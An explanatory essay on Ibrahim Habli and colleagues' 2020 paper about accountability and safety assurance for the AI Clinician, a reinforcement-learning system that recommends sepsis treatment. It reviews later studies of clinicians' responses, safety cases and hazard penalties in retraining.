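# Ibrahim Habli on accountability and safety of AI in health care

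## The 2020 paper and its example, an AI that recommends sepsis treatment

Some clinical software now interprets a patient's data and recommends a treatment. If a doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is harmed, people will want to know who deserves the blame and why anyone thought the software was safe enough to use. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) addresses both questions. Ibrahim Habli is a safety engineer in the computer science department at the University of York, Tom Lawton is a doctor at Bradford Teaching Hospitals, and Zoe Porter is a philosopher at York. The Bulletin of the World Health Organization published the paper online on 25 February 2020 and in its April issue, according to *Latest AAIP research paper in WHO Bulletin*, a notice from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme.

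The paper is short and conceptual, with no original data or experiments. It examines how doctors' use of one system, the AI Clinician, would affect accountability and safety. Researchers at Imperial College London built the system to recommend drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis.

Habli and colleagues argue that clinical AI weakens the usual grounds for blaming a clinician when a patient is harmed, because the clinician has less control over the decision and understands it less. They want assessments of moral accountability to include the AI's developers and the engineers who vouch for its safety. But in their view, none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions for accountability, so the conception of moral accountability needs updating.

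Habli and his co-authors argue that nobody can settle the safety of such a system while designing it. Developers usually make the argument for safety once, before the system is used, but they think it should change as evidence arrives from the wards. They also want some consensus, before a system goes into use, on how much loss of control and how much uncertainty is acceptable, and in which settings.

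Habli and his co-authors include developers and safety engineers among the people to be assessed, but they do not remove the clinician's accountability. They set legal questions aside in a single sentence. They criticise how developers assure safety and briefly mention strict regulation, but they do not examine any particular regulation. They also do not claim that the AI Clinician harmed anyone, since in 2020 it had not yet been used to treat anyone.

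### The terms of the argument

A person is morally accountable for a decision when others can justifiably blame or praise them for it. A surgeon who operates drunk deserves blame even if the patient recovers and nobody sues. Habli and his co-authors use "moral accountability" and "moral responsibility" interchangeably. They follow a philosophical tradition, going back to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), that treats blaming as a social practice. In this view, resentment and gratitude express how people think others have treated them, compared with what they expected.

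Legal liability is being answerable in law for harm, and it doesn't always coincide with blame. A surgeon who operates drunk is to blame but may owe no damages if the patient recovers. A hospital may have to pay compensation for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, and failing either one excuses a person. The control condition requires that the person had control over the decision or action. Suppose an infusion pump jams and gives a patient an overdose. The nurse who set it correctly had no control over the overdose. If she had ignored a fault alarm all morning, she would not be excused, because a loss of control that comes from recklessness is no excuse. The epistemic condition requires that the person sufficiently understood the decision and its likely consequences. A doctor who gives penicillin to an unconscious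 patient with an unrecorded allergy could not have known what would follow. If the allergy had been in the notes and the doctor had not looked, the ignorance would be negligent and would not excuse the doctor. Habli and colleagues draw the two conditions from modern work such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) and trace them back to Aristotle in the fourth century BCE. Philosophers still dispute how much control and understanding are enough.

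An assistive system makes recommendations and leaves the final decision to a human. The AI Clinician is assistive because it proposes a dose and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it, whereas a pacemaker delivers each pulse without a cardiologist's approval.

Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers commonly present it as a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For an infusion pump on an adult ward, the argument might be that the pump cannot exceed the dose a nurse has set, and the evidence might be alarm tests and an analysis of the software. That safety case would not cover a ward for premature babies, where a tiny error in volume matters far more. Writing the case down also exposes assumptions that people had been making without noticing, a point on which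 the paper quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. In septic shock, its severe form, intravenous fluids are no longer enough to maintain blood pressure, and the patient also needs vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

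In the traditional treatment that Habli and colleagues describe, doctors first set a target for mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries), usually above 65 millimetres of mercury. They then give fluid until it brings no further improvement, normally at least 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. If the shock persists, they start vasopressors. By 2020 doctors had come to doubt that one target suits every patient, and they disagreed about how to balance fluid and vasopressors. The guidance is still changing. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) contains 129 statements, 46 of them on matters that earlier editions had not addressed.

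So the AI Clinician was designed to recommend sepsis treatment when there was no agreed right answer, which makes advice attractive but bad advice hard to recognise.

### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It uses reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards to compute a rule for choosing actions. Normally a program tries actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that score well, as a chess program can by playing itself many times. Nobody could let a program experiment this way on people in intensive care, so the Imperial team used records of what doctors had already done.

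The team used a Markov decision process to put the records into a form that a program can calculate with. This model consists of situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and rewards. It assumes that, as in a board game with dice, the chances of what comes next depend only on the present situation and the chosen action, not on how that situation came about.

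The construction went as follows.

1. The team took 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and trained each version of the model on 80% of them. For each patient they extracted 48 features, among them age, vital signs, laboratory results and fluids received.
2. They cut up to three days of each record, around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour windows. Heart rates within a window became an average and urine output became a total.
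3. A clustering program sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar readings. Each group is a "state", and a patient passes from state to state as the illness develops.
4. The team divided fluid doses into five levels, the lowest being none, and did the same for vasopressors. Five times five gives 25 possible actions.
5. They counted how often each action, taken in each state, led to each other state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the system can recommend only what doctors had done reasonably often.
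6. A patient who was alive 90 days after admission earned the model 100 points. A death cost it 100. Nothing in between, such as a restored blood pressure, scored at all.

The program then looked for the action with the highest expected score in every state. In symbols, the worth of action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s',s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where *T* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, *R* is any reward received on arrival and *V* is the score to expect from there onwards. The factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Take invented numbers. If one dose gives a 60% chance of reaching a state worth 70 points and a 40% chance of one worth 10, its worth is 0.99 × (42 + 4), or about 46. If another dose reverses the two chances, it is worth about 34, and the program prefers the first. Starting from a random rule, the program repeats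 this comparison across all the states, re-estimating *V* each time, until nothing improves. The result amounts to a table with 750 rows and one pair of doses in each. At the bedside the software would match the patient's latest readings to the nearest state and look up the row.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's recommendations, describes the patient's course in the model as "a sequence of memoryless states". Two patients with the same current readings get the same advice, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse, unless the 48 features happen to reflect the difference. Doctors who have watched a patient since the morning do not reason this way. Habli and colleagues note that, because the model is memoryless, the system could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice.

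### What the tests on past records showed

Komorowski and colleagues could not test their system on patients, so they estimated how well it would have done. They gave most weight to past patients whose doctors had happened to choose the doses it would have recommended. On a second set of 79,073 American admissions, the recommended treatment scored a median of 84.5 on the scale from −100 to 100, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. The system tended to recommend less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors more often.

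Neither result establishes that following the advice saves lives. Doctors may agree with the software most often on the easier patients, who would have done well anyway. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The scoring method gives almost no weight to a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation, so many of the hard cases barely affect the system's score. They also found that in most of the 500 versions of the model that the Imperial team built, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored better than the doctors did. The score is therefore probably measuring something other than good treatment.

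Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because they did not have the original code, used 1-hour windows and chose a sicker group of 5,366 patients, so the original AI Clinician may not have the same failure. Their point about the 4-hour windows applies to the original. Within one window, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it. The record then shows a normal average pressure alongside a dose of vasopressor, and the program may infer that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

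The Imperial team published *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) to give more detail after several reviews of their work. The problem with time windows remains. In November 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reported from simulations that models trained on fixed windows can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. It also reported that the usual tests on past records cannot detect this weakness if those records have been divided the same way.

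For their argument, Habli and colleagues need a system whose advice a doctor might reasonably follow without being able to check it fully. The AI Clinician does not have to be better or worse than doctors to serve as that example, and the dispute over its merits rather helps their argument.

### Has anyone tried it on patients?

In 2020 the AI Clinician was a proof of concept. It had been developed on past data, and no doctor had followed its advice. Imperial College London's announcement of the 2018 results, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, mentions a plan to trial the system in British hospitals.

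Two later studies were at least planned. The first, XP1, began in March 2022 at Imperial's hospitals, with University College London Hospitals as a second site, according to the registry entry that Syfrah (2022) reproduces. It ran in "shadow mode": the software processed data from real patients, but the doctors treating them did not see its output. Other intensive care doctors said what doses they would give, both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, and rated that suggestion from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The entry gives an end date of August 2024, but it was last updated in October 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

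The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the software at the bedside in real time, on dedicated computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, including both patients and doctors. It was meant to test whether this was feasible before a large randomised trial of whether patients do better. Imperial College London last updated the study's entry in February 2023, when it expected to finish by June of that year, and the study's status is also unknown. No results from either study appear to have been published by December 2026.

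Festor, Jia and Gordon (2022) used the AI Clinician as a case study in safety assurance in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases and asked them to prescribe. Seeing the AI's suggestion changed their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour relative to doctors who saw none, and adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference. The experiment is good evidence that the advice influences prescriptions, but written cases cannot show whether it would improve them. The 2023 paper described the evaluation on current patients as "ongoing", and there is still no published trial in which doctors used the AI Clinician to treat patients.

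## Who answers for a harmful sepsis recommendation

Suppose a doctor prescribes the dose that the AI Clinician recommends, and it harms the patient. The doctor could have refused, but did not work out the dose and cannot reconstruct how the software arrived at it. Habli and colleagues' argument about who is accountable goes roughly like this.

1. A person is morally accountable for a decision only if they had control over it and sufficiently understood it.
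2. A doctor who acts on a recommendation meets both conditions for the final choice.
3. The doctor does not meet them well for the process that produced the recommendation. The doctor cannot change the calculation once it is running, cannot be sure that it reflects their clinical intentions, and often cannot find out how it turned the patient's data into a dose.
4. Developers and safety engineers fall short too. Developers cannot write down everything that sepsis treatment is meant to achieve. Safety engineers struggle to estimate the real risk to patients, and struggle to reduce it.
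5. So nobody robustly meets the traditional conditions for the system's own decisions.
6. Assessments of accountability should therefore include developers and safety engineers, and the concept of moral responsibility needs updating.

Habli and colleagues argue that the doctor has already handed over part of the thinking by letting the system interpret the data. This is their reply to a possible objection to the third step, that a recommendation is only advice. They add that workload and a growing reliance on automation also affect the final choice, so even the second step is less secure than it looks.

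The move from the fifth step to the sixth seems odd. If nobody meets the conditions, adding developers to the assessment only adds more people with an excuse. The word "robustly" helps, because control and understanding come in degrees and several people could each bear part of the blame. But the paper does not explain how to divide the blame or what the updated concept would be.

### Three examples from the bedside

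Patients lose fluid through their breath and skin, and no electronic record captures how much. Habli and colleagues suggest that the system could therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. This is a little puzzling, because leaving losses out of a record makes a patient seem to have more fluid than they do. The example makes more sense if it covers everything the system's inputs leave out, including swelling the doctor can see.

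However, this doctor can see the swelling and can decline to give the fluid. If they give it anyway, they have both control and knowledge, so the patient can fairly blame them.

The second example is harder on the doctor. A blood test comes back with a wildly abnormal value, which the doctor ignores because someone may have mishandled the sample or mistyped the result. The software may still use the false value, which could place the patient in a different group of similar patients, with a different recommended dose. If the doctor sees only the dose, they may act on a value they had already decided to disregard.

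The third example is the sudden change in vasopressor dose that a memoryless model can recommend. The doctor will notice the jump but may not be able to tell whether it is a mistake. Doctors are prone to clinical inertia, leaving a treatment unchanged when the patient's condition has changed, so the jump might be a correction that a busy doctor needed. Habli and colleagues count the system's constant vigilance as a possible benefit, though they add that inertia may not always be harmful. The doctor also has no agreed right answer to check the advice against. Nurses make minute-by-minute changes within the doctor's plan as well.

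The waterlogged patient is the most vivid of the three examples but the least useful to the argument, which depends on errors that a competent doctor at the bedside could not recognise.

### The clinician's dilemma

Patients tend to believe that their doctor acts with goodwill towards them, but goodwill plays no part in a program's output. Habli and colleagues think a patient could reasonably ask why the doctor followed the program's recommendation. A hospital might answer that the system only advises and the doctor decides. In the view of Habli and colleagues, this leaves the doctor with two equally bad choices. The doctor can take the time to form an independent opinion, in which case the AI adds little, or accept the advice blindly, which further weakens control and understanding.

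Neither half is obviously right, because people often find a second opinion useful after forming their own, and a doctor who has not worked out the best dose may still recognise a terrible one. Two experiments have studied how doctors handle bad advice about sepsis.

### Doctors in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, observed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

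The researchers wrote four safe and two unsafe recommendations for each doctor instead of using a real AI. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. That leaves about six unsafe recommendations that doctors neither stopped nor sought a senior opinion on.

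As a group, the doctors did not accept the advice blindly, but they seem to have caught the bad advice without understanding where it came from. The screen offered four kinds of explanation, and the team tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors. When the advice was unsafe, these doctors paid more attention to the screen as a whole than when it was safe, but no more to the explanations, and they did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more. Perhaps they compared the recommendation with the dose they already had in mind.

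But the doctors had a dose in mind because the experiment required them to examine the patient and commit to a prescription, without time pressure, before seeing the advice. This is the first half of the dilemma, so the result is weak evidence of what a tired doctor who looks at the screen first would do. The doctors also knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, two junior doctors who had rejected unsafe advice changed their minds when the nurse, following a script, argued for it.

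The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which came to about 44, compared with about 63 unsafe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation need not hurt anyone, since the doctor's own dose may be just as good, but it means the doctors were only roughly separating safe recommendations from unsafe ones.

### Doctors who adjusted the advice

The second experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did not make doctors commit themselves first. It used a real model, though not the AI Clinician. The model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatment doctors had actually given. That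 advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely.

The team then took six complex cases from real records and gave four to six of them to each of 228 American critical care physicians, who chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for each case. The team randomly assigned each physician to see AI advice that gave a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid, and hid the advice for one case picked at random. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their top rating for that case.

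| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did better, by a statistically significant margin, than physicians who saw options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect the physicians' own reasoning.

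The comparison with no advice matters more for the dilemma because it tests whether the AI adds anything. The gain over no advice was nine percentage points, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.077). The other two formats made no clear difference.

Physicians did so well despite poor advice because they often adjusted it. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of their decisions were for a neighbouring plan, which differed from it by one step in either fluid or vasopressors, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice. Typically they accepted the recommended fluid and changed the vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the poor recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case. One said, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

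Physicians do seem to have a third option besides ignoring the advice and obeying it, but I would not put too much weight on it yet. The increase in neighbouring plans under poor advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and with only six cases, the best plan may have been next to the poor recommendation by chance. Physicians who received advice also chose the exact recommended plan much more often than those who didn't (26.8% against 8.0%), and the team found no clear sign that they did so less when the recommendation was poor. Some of them were correcting the AI and others were probably deferring to it. The experts' ratings are also only a proxy for patient survival, which is the outcome that matters.

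### When overriding the AI is the mistake

A doctor can also harm a patient by rejecting good advice. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist doctors asked questions and ordered tests to work through cases. The system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% compared with 47%.

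The doctors worked alone, but specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Diagnosis differs from dosing because each of these cases had an expected diagnosis to score against, while experts still disagree about the right doses in sepsis.

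If a system were right in 83 cases out of 100, and doctors rejected its advice at the rates in the simulated ward, they would reject about 14 of the 17 wrong answers but also about 24 of the 83 right ones. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks, and stopping one dangerous dose may be worth losing several good ones. But as the system improves, doctors who remain equally suspicious will reject more right answers and catch fewer wrong ones.

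This changes the second half of the dilemma, because a doctor who accepts advice without working out the answer is not accepting it blindly if they have good evidence that the system does better than doctors. No doctor has that evidence for the AI Clinician.

### Do doctors need to understand the system?

Doctors already answer for treatments that they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) discuss these examples in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* and conclude that, as far as medical outcomes go, doctors could be justified in relying on a generally reliable AI that nobody can explain. A plausible explanation can even mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent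 recurrence, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

This is a strong objection to treating opacity as the main problem, but it does not justify following the AI Clinician. Doctors can defend prescribing lithium because they have evidence that it helps. Someone following the AI Clinician would have no trial evidence of benefit, which is a serious problem even if the lack of an explanation matters little. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves think explanations matter for another reason: patients want to share in decisions about their treatment.

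Sparrow and Hatherley also argue that people can assign responsibility despite uncertainty. If a cancer does not respond to a drug, people judge the doctor by whether the choice was justified on the information available. They would treat AI the same way. The designer is responsible for the system's design and performance, the physician and the institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. When something goes wrong, people should ask whether any of them failed in their duties. Sometimes none of them did, as when a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have anticipated.

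Sparrow and Hatherley's article came out before the 2020 paper, so it is not a reply. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Habli and colleagues ask who is accountable for the system's decision, while Sparrow and Hatherley ask who is accountable for building, buying and relying on the system. Someone could consistently answer "nobody" to the first question and name several people in answer to the second.

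### The York group's later answer

Habli and Porter later drew this distinction themselves. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, analyse statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". They mark a machine's outputs with an asterisk to keep them apart from human decisions, and they separate four kinds of responsibility. One is legal liability, and the others are these:

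- Causal responsibility means being one of the causes of an outcome.
- Role responsibility means having the tasks or duties that come with a position.
- Moral responsibility covers both being the author of an outcome and deserving blame for it.

A person is the author of an outcome, in their sense, if they helped to cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care, a requirement the 2020 paper does not list among its conditions. A doctor who knowingly follows a recommendation after every reasonable check may therefore be an author of the harm without deserving blame for it.

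The doctor who gives fluid to the waterlogged patient helps cause the harm and has probably failed in their duty of care. In the case of the false blood result, a doctor who could not have known that it affected the dose does not meet the foresight condition, but the developers might. If they could have foreseen that false results would reach the model, and neither screened them out nor warned anyone, people can fairly blame them for that omission, even though they never chose this patient's dose.

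Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, tried this kind of analysis on a system they were developing, which predicts complications in people with type 2 diabetes. They asked what would happen if each person did any of their tasks insufficiently, late or not at all. In one hypothetical case, the developer does not deal with flaws in the training data, the system makes a bad prediction and the clinician makes the wrong decision. The developer is morally responsible for the insufficient training and assurance, but the clinician would probably be the one held accountable for the wrong diagnosis.

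That last point is a prediction about how people will react, and the reaction may be unfair. Porter and colleagues call this the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to the accident takes the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The diabetes example suggests one way this could happen. Several of the proposed safeguards against bad predictions give the clinician more work, such as discussing the prediction with the patient, consulting the explanation and giving priority to clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues worry that this could overload clinicians and add to their burden of risk. The example is hypothetical, though, and they say the criteria for deciding who is accountable need more research.

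### Which steps hold up

The requirement of control and understanding still holds, and Porter and colleagues keep a version of it. Doctors also still control the final choice, at least when they have enough time to form a view.

Doctors also cannot control or fully understand how the software reaches a dose, but this excuses them less often than the 2020 paper suggests. A doctor mainly needs evidence of when the advice is reliable and a way to notice when a patient is an exception. If a hospital provides neither and still expects the doctor to catch every error, the doctor has a good excuse and the hospital bears some responsibility.

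The claim that nobody meets the conditions is true only of the individual recommendation. No developer picked the dose for this patient, but people chose the system's inputs and its 4-hour windows, and they could foresee some of the consequences. Developers and safety engineers should be part of the assessment because they have duties and may fail in them.

The call for a new concept of moral responsibility is the weakest part of the argument. The York group's later work mostly applies familiar conditions for responsibility to more people and more decisions, without needing a new concept. It is still hard to say who is responsible when a system harms a patient even though everyone who built, bought and used it took care. Sparrow and Hatherley would compare this to an unforeseeable allergic reaction, but the comparison works only if someone had good grounds, before the doctor relied on the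 system, to think it was safe enough to use.

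## How to show that the sepsis system is safe

A safety case usually provides the grounds for thinking a system is safe enough to rely on. In static assurance, developers settle the safety case before anyone uses the system. This approach suits an infusion pump, whose behaviour the makers can define and predict, but Habli and colleagues argue that it does not suit software that recommends sepsis treatment.

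### Why a safety case goes out of date

Hospital care changes as new drugs, infections and ideas about good practice arrive. By 2020, for example, doctors were already moving away from fluids and towards vasopressors. The AI Clinician learned from Boston admissions between 2001 and 2012, so a safety case written in 2020 would have been based on practice that was at least eight years old.

Using the system also changes the setting. Suppose the safety case assumes that a doctor checks every recommended dose, but after six months of sensible recommendations, busy doctors check fewer of them. One of the safety case's assumptions is then false, even though the AI Clinician's table of doses hasn't changed. Habli and his co-authors add that engineers cannot assure the software in isolation, because the system they are assuring now includes the doctor.

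The system's specification is based on a limited set of vital signs and laboratory results, so an engineer could also show that the software meets it perfectly and still not know whether the software is safe for every patient. Evidence from the wards helps less with this problem, because it tends to reveal a gap in the specification only after a patient has been harmed or nearly harmed and someone has traced the cause to the software.

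Habli and colleagues also complain that engineers often stop at robustness, or how well a system's performance holds up. Their example is overfitting, in which a model does well on the data it learned from and badly on new data. An engineer might report that accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in a new hospital. No one can tell from that figure whether the extra errors are harmless or mostly affect patients from a minority community that the training data barely covered.

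### Assurance that continues on the ward

Habli and colleagues propose dynamic assurance, in which people keep revising the safety argument after the system goes into use. This would involve measuring how much clinicians rely on the system and how it changes their practice, and studying how clinicians, patients and the software adapt to one another.

Denney, Pai and Habli had already proposed this idea in *Dynamic safety cases for through-life safety assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. In their scheme, engineers identify the doubtful points in a safety argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse whether their confidence should change, and respond. At a hospital using the AI Clinician, one doubtful point would be whether doctors check the doses it recommends. The hospital could log how often they change a recommendation. If the rate fell from, say, 30% to 5% in a year,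 engineers would re-examine this part of the argument, and the hospital might retrain its staff or suspend the system.

The 2020 paper contains no thresholds of this kind. Habli and his co-authors want agreement in advance on how much loss of control and uncertainty is acceptable, but they do not say who should reach it, how to measure a loss of control, what finding should trigger a revision, or who could order a hospital to switch the system off. Some of these omissions are forgivable in a short paper, but the gaps are hard to fill. For example, if doctors change fewer recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may have improved.

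Deaths are a less ambiguous measure, but a change in the death rate takes a long time to detect. About 20% of these patients die within 90 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 6,500 patients from before it introduced the system and another 6,500 from afterwards. Most intensive care units would take many years to treat that many. Hospitals would therefore also have to watch for dangerous decisions, which someone would have to define.

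### Four dangerous decisions

Festor and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician in 2022. The team included both the system's developers and safety engineers from York, Habli among them. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from York in which developers start from the ways a system could harm someone, turn these into safety requirements for the model, and gather evidence that the model meets them. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment.

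There was no agreed best treatment to compare against, so the team used clinical opinion and the literature to define treatment that was probably wrong. Each hazard is giving a patient in a particular condition too much or too little of a drug. The table gives mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP) in millimetres of mercury. CVP is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough and often poor guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

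| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Data points with that condition | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| Highest fluid dose | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

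Very low blood pressure occurred at 29,089 of the 984,269 data points, or about 3%. In more than half of these cases, doctors gave little or no treatment. This was more common in patients with lower organ failure scores and lower lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They had tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some dying patients probably remained in the data. The opposite hazard can also have a legitimate reason, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage.

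The team counted all of these as unsafe decisions. Doctors had made 21,489 in total, about 2.2% of the data points. (The rows of the table add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions met two definitions.) The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on the fourth, withholding fluid, was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system to avoid all four hazards, which reduced the total to 18,929.

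### What the 30-point penalty did

The team kept the original scores for survival and death and added a 30-point penalty for each recorded decision that met one of the four definitions. Suppose the program had valued leaving a very low blood pressure untreated at 46 points and a small dose of vasopressor at 34. The penalty lowers the value of leaving it untreated to 16 points, so the program recommends the vasopressor instead. After retraining, the system recommended low doses of vasopressors more often.

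Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 was large enough to change the recommendations. The figure is not an estimate of how much these decisions harm patients.

A penalty also discourages unsafe decisions without ruling them out. The retrained system would still have made 88% as many unsafe decisions as the doctors, which is a lot for decisions that Festor and colleagues call "obviously" dangerous. A simple filter could have blocked all of them, because the definitions of an unsafe decision use only a few readings and the dose. But the filter would also have blocked any that were right for the patient.

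The estimated value of the system's recommendations fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. Festor and colleagues consider this a small loss and see no real conflict between safety and performance. The penalty itself lowers the score, so the fall does not mean that more patients would die. For example, a patient who survives after one unsafe recommendation now earns about 70 points instead of 100.

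However, the estimates are hard to trust, because the doctors' treatment scored 0. If survival still scored 100 and death -100, a score of 0 would mean that about half the patients died, when the real figure is nearer 20%. A score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is also unrealistic.

The fall in unsafe decisions is better evidence, but it comes from an easy test. The team tested the retrained system on the records used to train it, against the same hazards it had learned to avoid. A harder test would use another hospital's records and hazards chosen by other experts. Festor and colleagues mention some hazards they had not yet included, such as giving rapid doses of fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

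The study answers the complaint about robustness, because the team started from harm to patients and worked back to the model. But it covered only assurance before deployment. The team left AMLAS's deployment stage for later, so they had no new evidence from use on the wards with which to revise the safety argument.

### From one hazard to a whole safety case

The four hazards concern the model's recommendations, but a patient's safety also depends on the doctors and the hospital. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a way to fit these together. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". For a sepsis system, the safety case would have three connected parts:

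- The ethical argument is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected.
- The system argument is that the software and the people using it remain sufficiently safe throughout the system's working life.
- The model argument is that the model meets the safety requirements that the rest of the system places on it.

There is a separate argument for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which the AI Clinician does not use.

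Their sepsis example is a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which Habli and colleagues had raised as a possibility in 2020. A rapid reduction can make blood pressure collapse, and a rapid increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. In an experiment separate from the 2022 study, York researchers tested a reinforcement learning model on 2,160 cases. The model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses in 756 cases (35%), while doctors had made such a change in 60 (3%).

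The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose, which a memoryless model otherwise lacks. They also added a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\lambda_2\,\max\bigl(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0\bigr)$$

Here *V*<sub>change</sub> is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and 0.25 times λ₂ for a change of 1.0. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 170 cases, or 8%.

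In the BIG structure, that 8% is evidence for the model argument. The system argument must cover the large changes that remain, perhaps by relying on doctors to notice and refuse them. Habli and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that this oversight weakens when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI. A hospital with this problem would have to change its culture or require the model to make fewer sudden changes. Finally, the ethical argument would have to justify the remaining risk to the patients who bear it.

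This makes it clearer where a threshold belongs in a safety case, but not what it should be. Habli and colleagues do not say whether 8% is acceptable. The doctors' 3% is not obviously the right target either, since it may partly reflect clinical inertia.

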